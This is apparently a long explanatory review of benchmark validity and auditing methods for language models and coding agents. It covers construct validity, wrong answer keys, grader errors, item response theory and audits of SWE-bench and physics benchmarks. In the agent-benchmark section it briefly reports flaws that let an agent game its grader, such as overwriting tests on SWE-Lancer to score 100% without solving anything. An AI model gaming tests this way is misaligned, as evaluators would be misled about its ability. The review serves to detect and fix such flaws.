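Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks to see how well their makers had justified them. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 papers. An AI model, GPT-4o mini, screened these down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and excluded 77.

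The reviewers used a codebook, a fixed set of questions about the phenomenon each benchmark was meant to measure, the task, the metric and the claims. For each paper, one reviewer answered the questions, a second converted the answers into standard categories, and the first checked the categories.

Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested ideas such as "harmlessness", so only about 41% of all the papers had a widely agreed definition. The reviewers found some evidence of construct validity in 53.4%, but they counted even an author's suggestion that the design better captured what users wanted. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

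Sampling was often poor too. About 39% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on items that happened to be available. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score may not predict performance on problems with larger numbers.

These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Still, ordinary disagreement between reviewers is unlikely to explain a figure as low as 16%. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

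Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark makers:

1. Define the phenomenon, say what the definition excludes, and measure its parts separately.
2. Measure only that phenomenon, for example by checking whether a strict answer format lowers scores.
3. Choose items that represent the full range of the task.
4. When reusing a dataset, report its limitations and compare results on the old and new versions.
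5. Prepare for contamination by testing for it and keeping some items private.
6. Justify the number of items and report the uncertainty in scores.
7. Analyse errors to see whether models fail for reasons unrelated to the phenomenon.
8. Justify each step from the definition to the final claim.

An outsider can do the error analysis with only the questions, answer keys and responses. Model A failed 26 DoseCheck items. If 15 of those responses gave a safe, correctly calculated dose that the grader rejected for its rounding, more than half of the model's failures would be due to rounding rather than medical errors.

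### What MMLU measures

In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) examined whether MMLU's overall score is a sound measure of general capability. They analysed the responses of 1,000 openly available models to all 14,042 questions across 57 subjects, and concluded that the score mainly reflects recall of facts rather than reasoning.

They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each item together. Its basic equation here is:

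P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates weaker from stronger models. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Paquin and Jain then tested whether features of the wording, such as the density of names or the length of the reasoning chain, explained which items were difficult. They compared science and technology questions with the rest.

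The results are much weaker than the conclusion suggests. Ability on the science questions correlated at 0.965 with ability on the others, so the two are distinguishable but very close. The wording features explained only 3.57% of the variation in difficulty. Under the strictest method, the overall test for a difference between the two groups of questions gave a p-value of 0.060, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Only the density of names clearly had a different effect in the two groups.

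Ranking models on science questions alone doesn't seem to reorder them more than ranking them on another group of subjects would. Paquin and Jain also warn that 22% of the top 50 models on the full test drop out of the top 50 on science questions, but 22.4% dropped out when they used comparable blocks of whole subjects. When they drew random sets of questions of the same size, 14.4% dropped out.

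The study has its own construct validity problem, because it uses science questions to represent reasoning and all other questions to represent recall. Paquin and Jain acknowledge that college biology requires plenty of recall and that formal logic, which MMLU puts outside science, requires reasoning. Earlier work they cite supports their conclusion better. In that work, asking models to reason step by step did not improve MMLU scores but greatly improved scores on a harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Wrong answer keys do not seem to explain their findings, which held after items with known errors were removed.

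One can reasonably treat MMLU as a broad test of exam knowledge. Someone choosing a model for engineering should look at the scores for the relevant subjects, though these are less certain because they come from fewer questions.

### Who chooses the construct

A benchmark can measure its defined construct well even if the definition suits some people better than others. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, argue that wealthy companies and elite institutions have too much influence over what AI researchers count as progress. They find in benchmarking four of the five forms of oppression that the political philosopher Iris Marion Young described.

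Exploitation occurs when many researchers work to improve scores but well-funded companies collect most of the benefit. Marginalisation affects those whose work does not fit the popular tests, such as researchers who study less widely used languages. Powerlessness means that researchers must compete under rules they can't change. Cultural imperialism means that one group's standards are treated as neutral. Branford and Kraft's example is Perspective API, an automated tool for scoring toxic language, which whole research communities adopted despite its biases.

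They call this an avoidable structural injustice. Most of the people involved act in good faith, but the most powerful could change the system and have not done so.

Branford and Kraft consider several objections. They grant that anyone can publish a benchmark, but argue that few benchmarks become standards and that large companies are best placed to profit from those that do. They also grant that some research is expensive, but think this is partly because current benchmarks reward scale. They accept that science needs shared standards, and want a wider range of people to debate them and limit each one to a particular context.

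This convincingly explains why some constructs receive so little attention. It does not show that a particular score is wrong, since rich companies and community groups can both produce either accurate or bad tests. Branford and Kraft also go too far when they say that many prominent benchmarks only mislead the public and shut out outsiders. Scores on different benchmarks are correlated, so they give at least some information about performance elsewhere.

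An auditor can test how much the choice of definition matters in a given case. For DoseCheck, nurses from a children's ward and parents of patients could write their own definition of a helpful answer, and the auditor could build a second set of items from it. If Model A and Model B rank in the opposite order on the new items, the hospital has to decide whose definition fits its purpose. If the order stays the same, the choice of definition probably made little difference to this purchase.

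### From a test score to "this model reasons"

Suppose a developer reports a score of 95% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems, and announces that its model reasons. The auditor can set out the chain like this:

| Step | In this case |
|---|---|
| Background concept | Reasoning, in all the senses used by philosophers, psychologists and teachers |
| Defined construct | Solving mathematics problems that take several steps of basic arithmetic |
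| Task | Giving short answers to grade-school word problems |
| Metric | Share of answers that exactly match the key |
| Score | 95% |
| Claim | "This model reasons" |

The definition is much narrower than the claim. The task also requires reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a model could reason correctly and still fail because of a multiplication error. GSM8K's developers gave their own model a calculator to reduce this problem, but Bean and colleagues would build one into the benchmark so that every model has it.

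A correct answer may also come from memory. Bean and colleagues report that scores fell significantly on new questions similar to GSM8K's, probably because of contamination. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) cites GSM-Symbolic, a study showing that controlled changes to such problems can lower scores. The 2026 paper also found that models' results on its own tasks, which used invented languages, did not match their results on established benchmarks. It presents poor construct validity in some of those benchmarks as a more plausible explanation than the two kinds of test measuring different abilities.

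The auditor could rewrite 100 of the problems with new names and numbers, keeping the steps and difficulty the same. If the model gets 93 right, the developer can fairly say that it solves grade-school word problems, including ones it has not seen. If it gets 70 right, even that claim is too strong, and the auditor should look for memorised answers. Neither result is much evidence of skill at legal argument or planning a hospital rota, which would need separate tests and evidence from real use.

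The auditor's finding is only that this score does not establish that the model reasons, though it may well do so. The finding should include a claim that the evidence does support, such as "the model answered 95% of GSM8K's questions correctly, and 93 of 100 rewritten ones". A computer-checked proof of a new theorem would be far better evidence of reasoning, because there would have been no published answer to memorise.

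## Finding wrong answer keys and grading errors

A score of 95% on GSM8K also depends on correct answer keys and a grader that recognises correct answers. The pharmacist could recalculate all 200 DoseCheck keys in a few days. MMLU has about 70 times as many questions, and many of them need a specialist to check them, so auditors of large benchmarks try to identify the items most likely to be faulty and review those.

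### The procedure

Recent audits of question-and-answer benchmarks mostly follow some version of these steps:

1. Choose candidates, usually items on which the models' responses form a suspicious pattern, and mix in some items that look fine.
2. Have a qualified reviewer answer each item without seeing the key, then compare that answer with the key and the models' responses.
3. Decide whether the model, the grader or the benchmark was at fault.
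4. Correct the item if there is a defensible correction, remove it if there isn't, and publish the result as a new version.

The unsuspicious items in step 1 are controls. A reviewer who expects every item to be faulty will probably find faults, and the controls measure how often that happens. The reviewer shouldn't see the key in step 2, because someone who has read "11.25" will tend to look for a calculation that produces it.

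*From Small to Large* (2026), a study of language models on medical questions, followed most of this procedure using the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 as the reviewer. The reviewer received 612 questions in shuffled order. The four leading models disagreed on 445 of them, all twelve tested models had missed another 107, and the last 60 were a random sample of those that all twelve had answered correctly. The reviewer couldn't see which group a question came from or what other models had answered. It chose its own answer, then rated the key as correct, no better than an alternative, ambiguous or flawed, wrong, or outdated (medical guidelines change). A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, upheld 125 of the 136 flags.

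The second review is a good idea because it tests each flag against an argument that the flag is wrong. But the first reviewer could see the answer key from the start, so the review was only partly blind. The audit also relied on AI models rather than doctors.

For step 3, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives definitions that also work in other subjects. The last column shows how they apply to the paracetamol question in DoseCheck.

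| Fault | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | The question and key are sound, but the response is wrong | The model divides 270 by 120 instead of 24 and answers 2.25 ml |
| Grader error | The question, key and response are all sound, but the grader fails the response | The model answers "11.25 ml every 6 hours", and the grader takes the last number, 6 |
| Benchmark error | The question or key is defective | The question leaves out the strength of the syrup |

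Their reviewers checked the question and answer key before grading the response. This order matters because a response can't be fairly marked wrong on a question with no definite answer. A missing assumption counts as a benchmark error only if the answer depends on it and a reader can't clearly infer it from the question.

### Agreement among strong models

When several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key is worth checking. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a test of this idea by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder. They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same answer, which differed from the key. The key was wrong on 63 of them, and the other six remain unresolved.

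One of the 69 questions is what happens to US net exports and GDP when an American buys an entertainment system made in China. According to the answer key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is right because GDP counts only what a country produces itself.

An auditor still can't simply replace the key with the models' answer. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63 cases, but one question had no fully correct option, and on another the experts chose an option that was neither the key's answer nor theirs.

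To find out what unanimous agreement misses, Yue and Vance compared their results with MMLU-Redux, an earlier set of MMLU questions that human experts had re-checked. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), which introduced it, reported simple copying mistakes, such as a question whose source gives B as the answer while MMLU gives C, as well as questions with no correct option or several. Correcting the errors also changed the ranking of models. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 of the keys in Yue and Vance's comparison. The twelve models unanimously disagreed with the original key in only 34 of those cases, so the method missed 51 known errors, or 60%. The method also found 29 wrong keys that MMLU-Redux had not corrected, so the experts' list was incomplete as well.

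Requiring unanimity makes the flags reliable but misses many faults, since a single model that has memorised a wrong key can prevent a flag. A looser rule gives more false alarms. In *From Small to Large*, at least eight of the twelve models gave the same non-key answer on 94 of the questions that all twelve missed. The reviewers upheld the flag on 59 of these (63%), compared with at least 91% for Yue and Vance's unanimous disputes. The subjects and reviewers were different, so the comparison is only a rough guide to the increase in false alarms.

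Agreement among only a few models is also weaker evidence that a key is wrong. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) used three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images. On 134 questions, all the usable answers were the same and contradicted the key, but on 17 of those only two models gave a usable answer. The study calls all 134 "candidates" rather than errors, because models often make the same mistakes.

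Auditors who can only run small models can also replace the wrong options in multiple-choice questions with the names of unrelated cities, as Song and Park (2026) did in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*. The right answer should then be obvious even to a weak model, so a question that models still get wrong may have a bad key or garbled text. The change can also break a sound question. For example, a correct answer of "all of the above" stops making sense once the options above it are cities. Song and Park therefore send the flagged questions to human reviewers.

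### Item statistics

Researchers were using statistics to find wrong labels before today's language models existed. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, credit Curtis Northcutt and co-authors with confident learning, a method from 2021. It trains a classifier on labelled examples, then looks for held-out examples that the classifier confidently assigns to a class other than their label. Northcutt and co-authors used it to show that widely used test sets contained many label errors.

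Confident learning suits a dataset of animal photographs, where "cat" means the same thing throughout. In a multiple-choice exam, option C on one question is unrelated to option C on the next, so a classifier has no stable class to learn. Newer methods instead find likely errors from the pattern of which models pass which items.

*Fantastic Bugs* (2025) starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each item, containing 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. It then calculates three statistics:

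- The item–total correlation measures whether models that pass an item also tend to do well on the whole benchmark.
- The tetrachoric correlation measures whether models that pass one item tend to pass another, treating each pass or fail as the visible result of a continuous underlying ability.
- The scalability coefficient measures how consistently the models' results follow an order of difficulty. It falls when models pass a harder item but fail an easier one.

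Suppose five models pass 120, 140, 160, 170 and 174 of the 199 DoseCheck items other than item 42, and only the two weakest pass item 42. The correlation between passing item 42 and the score on the other items is −0.92. The item seems to penalise stronger models, as an item with a wrong key would.

The theory behind the flags assumes that a model's average score captures all of its ability relevant to the benchmark, and that among models of equal ability, passing one item doesn't make passing another more likely. If both assumptions hold, none of the correlations should be negative, so the method flags items that have negative ones. But a sound item can also break the first assumption. If a benchmark mostly tests coding but includes a few image questions, a model that is strong at coding and weak at vision could produce a negative correlation on a sound image question.

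The researchers tried the statistics on 997 GSM8K questions, 88 of which people had identified as invalid. According to their account for the Stanford AI Lab, the three statistics found many more of these than two simpler measures of disagreement among models. They found invalid questions fastest near the top of the list and then levelled off. Each also found different faults, so an auditor should run all three.

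Experts then inspected the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark with the highest rate of confirmed faults, they confirmed 42 of the 50 (84%). Inspecting the most suspicious items first is an efficient use of reviewers' time, but this rate can't be used to estimate how many faults remain further down the list.

One of the nine was ThaiExam, taken from Thai exams for school students and investment professionals. A native speaker found that scanning software had misread the Thai numeral seven as three, which invalidated some answer keys, and that some "logical reasoning" questions depended on cultural norms. Reviewers relying on a translation would often have missed such problems.

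### Item response theory

Land and Bikel add two parameters, c and d, to the formula that Paquin and Jain used for MMLU:

P(pass) = c + (d − c) ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

As before, θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates models, but b now marks the ability at which the chance of passing is halfway between c and d. The new parameters set the two ends of the curve:

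- c is the chance that a very weak model matches the key. With four options it is often about 0.25, but it can be lower if a tempting wrong option attracts weak models.
- d is the chance that an extremely strong model matches the key. It should be close to 1.

If the key is wrong, weak models still match it sometimes by guessing. Strong models work out the right answer and fail. The best value of d is then close to 0, below c, so the curve falls as ability rises. The table gives the chance of passing a four-option item with a = 2, b = 0 and c = 0.25, where an ability of 0 is average:

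| Ability (θ) | Correct key (d = 1) | Wrong key (d = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 33.9% | 22.0% |
| 0 | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 91.1% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 98.7% | 0.4% |

A very difficult item with a correct key looks different. Most models fail it, but the strongest ones do better than the rest.

Land and Bikel collected the results of 114 models on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Three were factual multiple-choice tests, and four were preference benchmarks, in which a model picks the best of two or more responses. They estimated each model's ability from 16,300 items on which better models generally did better, so that wrong keys would have little influence on the estimates. They then held these estimates fixed and fitted a curve to each item separately.

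The obvious next step is to flag items with a low d, but the fitted value can be misleading. One item with a wrong key came out with a d of 0.73 because the fitting procedure had settled on a poor solution. Land and Bikel therefore fitted each item twice more, once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0, and compared the results:

Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

ℓ is the average log-likelihood, a measure of how well the curve fits the models' actual passes and fails. If Δℓ is above zero, the falling curve fits better and the item gets a flag.

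This method flagged 874 of the 19,164 items in the analysis. Of these, 81% were either wrong or "subjective", meaning that more than one answer was acceptable, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. But the unflagged group is about twenty times larger, so its 3% comes to roughly 550 items, against about 710 in the flagged group. The method therefore probably missed more than 40% of the faults.

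Land and Bikel also tried a much simpler method, ranking items by how often the ten strongest models disagreed with the key, and it did nearly as well. Excluding subjective items, 91.5% of the top 200 on that list had wrong keys, compared with 95% for item response theory. With only seven models in total, the simpler method did slightly better, at 75% of the top 100 compared with 71%. An auditor with a handful of models should probably count disagreements, and use item response theory only with results from several dozen models of widely varying ability.

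These percentages also depend on GPT-5.4's judgment. People couldn't realistically review 20,000 items, so Land and Bikel gave GPT-5.4 models' arguments on both sides and had it decide whether each key was wrong. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models. Removing it from the group barely changed the ranking of items, but it could still share mistakes with the others. When people reviewed the top flags, they found that GPT-5.4 had caught many real faults but sometimes judged a key correct when "subjective" would have been more accurate.

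The method's false alarms are hard to avoid. Land and Bikel assumed that all the keys in their GPQA sample were correct, because experts had written and checked them, but the method flagged six of the 165 items. On those six, weak models seemed to guess while stronger ones converged on a plausible wrong answer. This produces the same falling curve as a wrong key, so only someone who knows the subject can tell the two apart.

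It also can't use an item on which every model gives the same answer, because that item doesn't show how results change with ability. Land and Bikel removed these items before fitting and found 27 that every general-purpose model had failed. Those 27 are some of the most suspicious items in the set, so an auditor should pull them out and read them first.

Land and Bikel read the flagged items and found that many errors came from older benchmarks. Mistakes in GSM8K, for instance, reappear in later tests built from it. Other errors came from automatic rules for choosing the preferred response. In one item on business etiquette in Japan, the preferred response says that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. An auditor who finds a wrong key should trace it to its source and check anything else that copied from that source.

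### Grading errors

The methods above can flag a grading error, since a bad grader also makes good models fail. Confirming one takes more work, because the reviewer has to read the models' responses as well as the question and key.

The Stanford researchers inspected the first 100 GSM8K questions as graded on HELM, a public evaluation platform. About 30 were invalid: 28 had grading problems, one was ambiguous and one had a wrong key. A grader might, for example, accept "4" but reject "$4.00". The researchers also gave OpenAI's o1 model the questions, keys and sample responses and asked it to find the faults. Stanford AI Lab reports that 98% of o1's flags were right, but this figure doesn't measure how many faults o1 missed.

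Rule-based graders tend to compare text too literally. An AI judge, which is an AI model used as the grader, can avoid that fault but may not understand the subject well enough. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, using Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems with its own AI judge, Omni-Judge.

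To clean the problems, a mathematician first read all of them twice, and the team edited 647 and tagged 247 as unsuitable for marking against an exact answer. Some of the tagged problems ask for a proof, although the answer key is only something like "Yes, proven". Others are missing a picture they need, including one that asks for the perimeter of "the figure shown". GPT-5 asked for the figure, and Omni-Judge marked that response wrong.

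Ballon and colleagues then ran five models on the remaining 4,181 problems and had both Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini mark the responses. The two judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of those disagreements. Fourteen involved faulty keys or questions that the cleaning had missed. In the rest, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, usually because it couldn't tell whether two expressions were equal.

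If the sample is typical, Omni-Judge misjudged only about 280 of GPT-5's answers in this way, or 7% of the total. GPT-5's overall score was almost the same under both judges, so the wrong passes and wrong fails must have largely cancelled out. Other models' scores differed more, and on the hardest problems one model scored 12 percentage points lower under Omni-Judge than under GPT-5 mini. An auditor should therefore compare judges item by item and not rely on similar totals.

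GPT-5 mini was the better judge, but it had instructions to treat every key as correct. One key listed four pairs of numbers as the full solution to a problem that has other solutions too. When GPT-5 gave the complete solution, GPT-5 mini marked it wrong and Omni-Judge marked it correct. An auditor should fix the keys before choosing a judge, or a judge that follows them will look worse than it is. Comparing two judges also can't reveal mistakes that both make, so the auditor should read some of the responses on which they agree.

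### The 2026 physics re-grading

Ansari and colleagues audited six physics benchmarks on which leading models had seemed to struggle, matching each problem to a physicist in the relevant subfield. On four, the physicists examined only problems that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. On the other two, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, they examined problems regardless of how the model had done.

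An audit of 308 apparent failures attributed 194 to the benchmark, 95 to the grader and only 19 to the model. The true number of grader errors may be higher, because they could not be counted on CMT-Benchmark and CritPt. In one case, the answer key for the tension in a rope was √6P/18 and the model answered P/(3√6). The two are equal, but the grader, which measures how many edits separate one formula from another, scored the answer zero.

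GPT-5.6 Sol's scores rose sharply after the corrections:

| Benchmark | Problems before and after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

After the audit, the model's score on HLE-Physics (the physics part of a test called Humanity's Last Exam) rose from 47.3% on 202 problems to 78.7% on 116. The model didn't pass more problems, since those scores are equivalent to about 96 and 91 passes. The score rose because the physicists removed 86 problems, all of which the model had failed. If those problems were defective, removing them was right. But nobody looked for defective problems among those the model had passed, where it may have matched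 a wrong key or guessed what an ambiguous question meant. Leaving those in probably makes the corrected score somewhat too high. Ansari and colleagues reply that on the removed problems, the model's solution was often correct and the key wrong.

CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, is better evidence that the original scores were too low. The physicists reviewed all 50 problems, repaired 29 and removed one, and the grader stayed the same. Repairs still involve judgement, and adding an assumption could make a problem easier, although the physicists tried to avoid this.

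The CritPt result is harder to interpret. Ansari and colleagues didn't have the official answers, so the physicists worked blind to the key and derived their own answers for the 56 problems they had the expertise to review. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on those 56 before anyone changed a question, but the published score of 32.3% covers all 70 problems, and the 14 they didn't review may be harder. Without the official answers, it's also impossible to tell wrong answer keys from grading errors.

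The 19 confirmed model errors are informative because their questions and answer keys had passed review. One problem asked for the sum of three numbers. The model correctly worked out the numbers, 48, 16 and 128, but on all four attempts it added their reciprocals instead.

### Correcting or removing an item

An auditor can often fix a faulty item instead of removing it. One CritPt problem asked for the energy of a magnetic system without giving the full equation, and two common conventions lead to answers that differ by a factor of four. The reviewer added the equation, which left only one correct answer and didn't change the physics. Removing items is simpler, but it shrinks the benchmark and can change what the benchmark covers, especially if the faults cluster in one subject.

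Even benchmarks written by experts can need many corrections. FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, had 350 problems until June 2026. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a new version that corrected 123 problems in the three lower tiers and 12 in the hardest tier, and removed five from the lower tiers and seven from the hardest. Errors therefore affected 147 problems, or 42%. The changelog does not explain how Epoch AI found the errors, or how many involved a wrong answer rather than unclear wording.

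Epoch AI has published only twelve of the problems, to keep the rest out of training data. Most outsiders therefore can't check the corrections, although OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to part of it. Epoch AI kept the old version available, so readers can tell which version a score belongs to.

The type of correction determines what the auditor has to run again. If DoseCheck's makers fix a key or change the grader to accept 11.3 ml, they can re-mark the responses they already have. If they change the wording of a question, every model on the leaderboard has to be rerun on that item, because the old responses were to the old wording.

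## Auditing coding and agent tasks

The pharmacist can check a DoseCheck item at a desk because it has only a question, an answer key and a grader. Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are AI models that take a series of actions, such as running commands and editing files, before submitting a result. Agent tasks run in a software environment with many more parts, which can conflict with each other even when each one looks fine alone.

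### How a coding task works

SWE-bench and its successors take their tasks from the public history of software projects. Each task starts from an issue, a report of a bug or missing feature, and the change that programmers made to resolve it. As OpenAI explains, the agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the change. After the agent edits the code, the grader runs tests that the agent has never seen, and the agent has to pass them all. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. The rest, called regression tests, pass both before and after the fix, so failing one means the agent broke something else.

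The programmers' own change serves as the reference solution, but any code that passes the tests counts as correct. A failure can therefore come from the agent, the instruction, the environment or the tests.

Suppose DoseCheck's makers add a coding task. The agent gets the source code of a hospital's dose calculator and the instruction "Round each volume so that a nurse can measure it." For the child in item 117, the calculator displays 11.25 ml, and the hidden test requires 11.3. A programmer who uses Python's built-in rounding function gets 11.2, because that function rounds ties to the nearest even digit. A nurse can measure 11.2 ml, so the programmer fails the test despite following the instruction.

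Mismatches like this are common because people often wrote the parts of a task for another purpose. OpenAI points out that programmers write issues for colleagues, often during long discussions, and write tests to check one particular change. Experts who write tasks from scratch also create mismatches. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* that these experts become attached to their own solution and assume its unstated choices are obvious. In one data-analysis task, the instruction named one file, but the reference solution read another. Another task required a list of drugs in a chemical notation, but the grader searched for a drug's ordinary name. Several rounds of human review had missed both faults.

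### Task validity and outcome validity

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) divides the faults in agent benchmarks into failures of task validity and failures of outcome validity. A task has task validity if an agent can complete it if and only if the agent has the ability being tested. It has outcome validity if a pass means that the agent completed the task.

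The dose calculator task would lack task validity if a copy of the finished fix were left in the agent's folder, since an agent could pass without being able to program, or if the calculator didn't start, since no agent could pass. It would lack outcome validity if the test tried only one child's dose, since a calculator that displayed 11.3 ml for everybody would pass.

Zhu and colleagues turned these ideas into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, drawing on 17 benchmarks that leading developers used or that had won awards. To assess task validity, an auditor checks, for example, whether the instructions specify software versions, whether the environment resets between tasks, whether the agent can reach the answers, and whether an automatic solver can complete the task. The checks for outcome validity depend on the grading method. If the grader searches a response for the correct answer, for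 example, the auditor tries a response that lists every possible answer. If the agent has to change something, such as a flight booking, the auditor checks whether the grader accepts every correct end state and detects unwanted changes elsewhere. A third group of checks covers how the benchmark's makers report results and disclose known weaknesses.

They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting. Some of the faults had large effects:

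| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline customer service) | An agent that does nothing passes the tasks that are deliberately impossible | A do-nothing agent scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | The agent can overwrite the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The tests vary the numbers in the data but not its shape or memory layout | Scores about 31 percentage points too high |
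| OSWorld (web browser section) | Websites changed after release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score 28 points too low |

On τ-bench, the do-nothing agent beat an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some tasks tested the useful skill of recognising that a customer can't change a non-refundable ticket, but the grader only checked that the booking data stayed the same, so a correct refusal and no response both passed. An auditor can easily find this kind of fault by submitting nothing and seeing which tasks pass.

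The checklist is also useful before a benchmark is released. Zhu and colleagues applied it to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark they were developing, and removed faults that had inflated scores by 33 percentage points. Their findings on the other benchmarks date from 2025, so their developers may have fixed some of the faults since.

### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to remove faulty tasks from SWE-bench. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. Over the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures reflected limitations of the models or flaws in the benchmark.

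For the audit it published on 23 February 2026, OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team re-checked any fault they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests were too "narrow", enforcing details of the programmers' own solution and rejecting other correct ones. In 18.8%, they were too "wide", checking for features the description didn't mention. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

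One narrow test concerned pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue was a request for diagrams to show the data types declared in the code. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which programmers wrote as part of their fix but which does not appear in the issue. An agent could produce perfect diagrams and still fail, because the tests crash before they check any diagram.

The example of a wide test comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. Its programmers resolved three issues with the same function in a single change. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the issue described but failed the tests for the other two.

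The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems reviewed in this audit, all of which were difficult for o3. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because of these faults and contamination.

On SWE-Bench Pro, the successor that OpenAI recommended, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Each flagged task then went through two separate reviews. In the agent review, AI agents ran the tests and investigated failed attempts several times per task, and a researcher made the final decision. In the human review, five engineers judged each task from the instruction, tests and reference solution before looking at the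 automated analysis.

The agent review judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark) and the engineers 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The faults were mainly of four types, all of which could occur in the dose calculator task:

| Fault | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The test calls a function named round_volume, which the instruction doesn't mention | Correct solutions fail |
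| Underspecified prompt | The instruction gives no rounding rule, but the test requires 11.3 | Correct solutions fail |
| Low-coverage tests | The test tries only one child's dose | Incomplete solutions pass |
| Misleading prompt | The instruction asks for rounding down, but the test requires 11.3 | Solutions that follow the instruction fail |

OpenAI now calls wide tests "underspecified prompts", so the SymPy fault would be classed as a fault in the instruction. Either label is reasonable, because the task could be repaired by cutting the tests or expanding the description. Totals from different audits are therefore easier to compare than their breakdowns by type. Even within this audit, the engineers' categories overlapped with those from the agent review in only 74% of cases. They differed most on low-coverage tests, which were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers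 and 4.1% according to the agent review.

Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number of faulty tasks may be higher. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in finding faults, because its models look better when a failure turns out to be the benchmark's fault. Later work by people with less reason to criticise the benchmark eases this concern.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes one of the benchmark's original authors, repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. The total of 480, or 66%, isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30%. In 228 of the repaired tasks, the changes were almost always to the grading files, for example to stop a script from running a whole project's tests when only a few mattered. Many of those faults would rarely have changed a score. But another 141 tasks had tests that required something the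 instruction didn't mention, which is the fault OpenAI emphasised.

In one of these tasks, software had to list the applications on a computer. If it couldn't read an application's name, the test required "Sample", but agents that followed the instruction reported "Sample.app". No agent had passed before the team added a phrase to the instruction about removing the ".app" ending. They left the test unchanged, and all five systems they tried then passed, which is strong evidence that the earlier failures came from the instruction.

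### Passes that should be failures

OpenAI's first audit started from failures, and removing unfair tasks does not stop wrong solutions from passing. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,487 passing attempts on five coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. An AI agent divided each instruction into separate requirements and wrote new tests for any that the submitted code seemed to miss. A new test counted only if the reference solution passed it and a second AI agent agreed that the instruction required the behaviour being tested.

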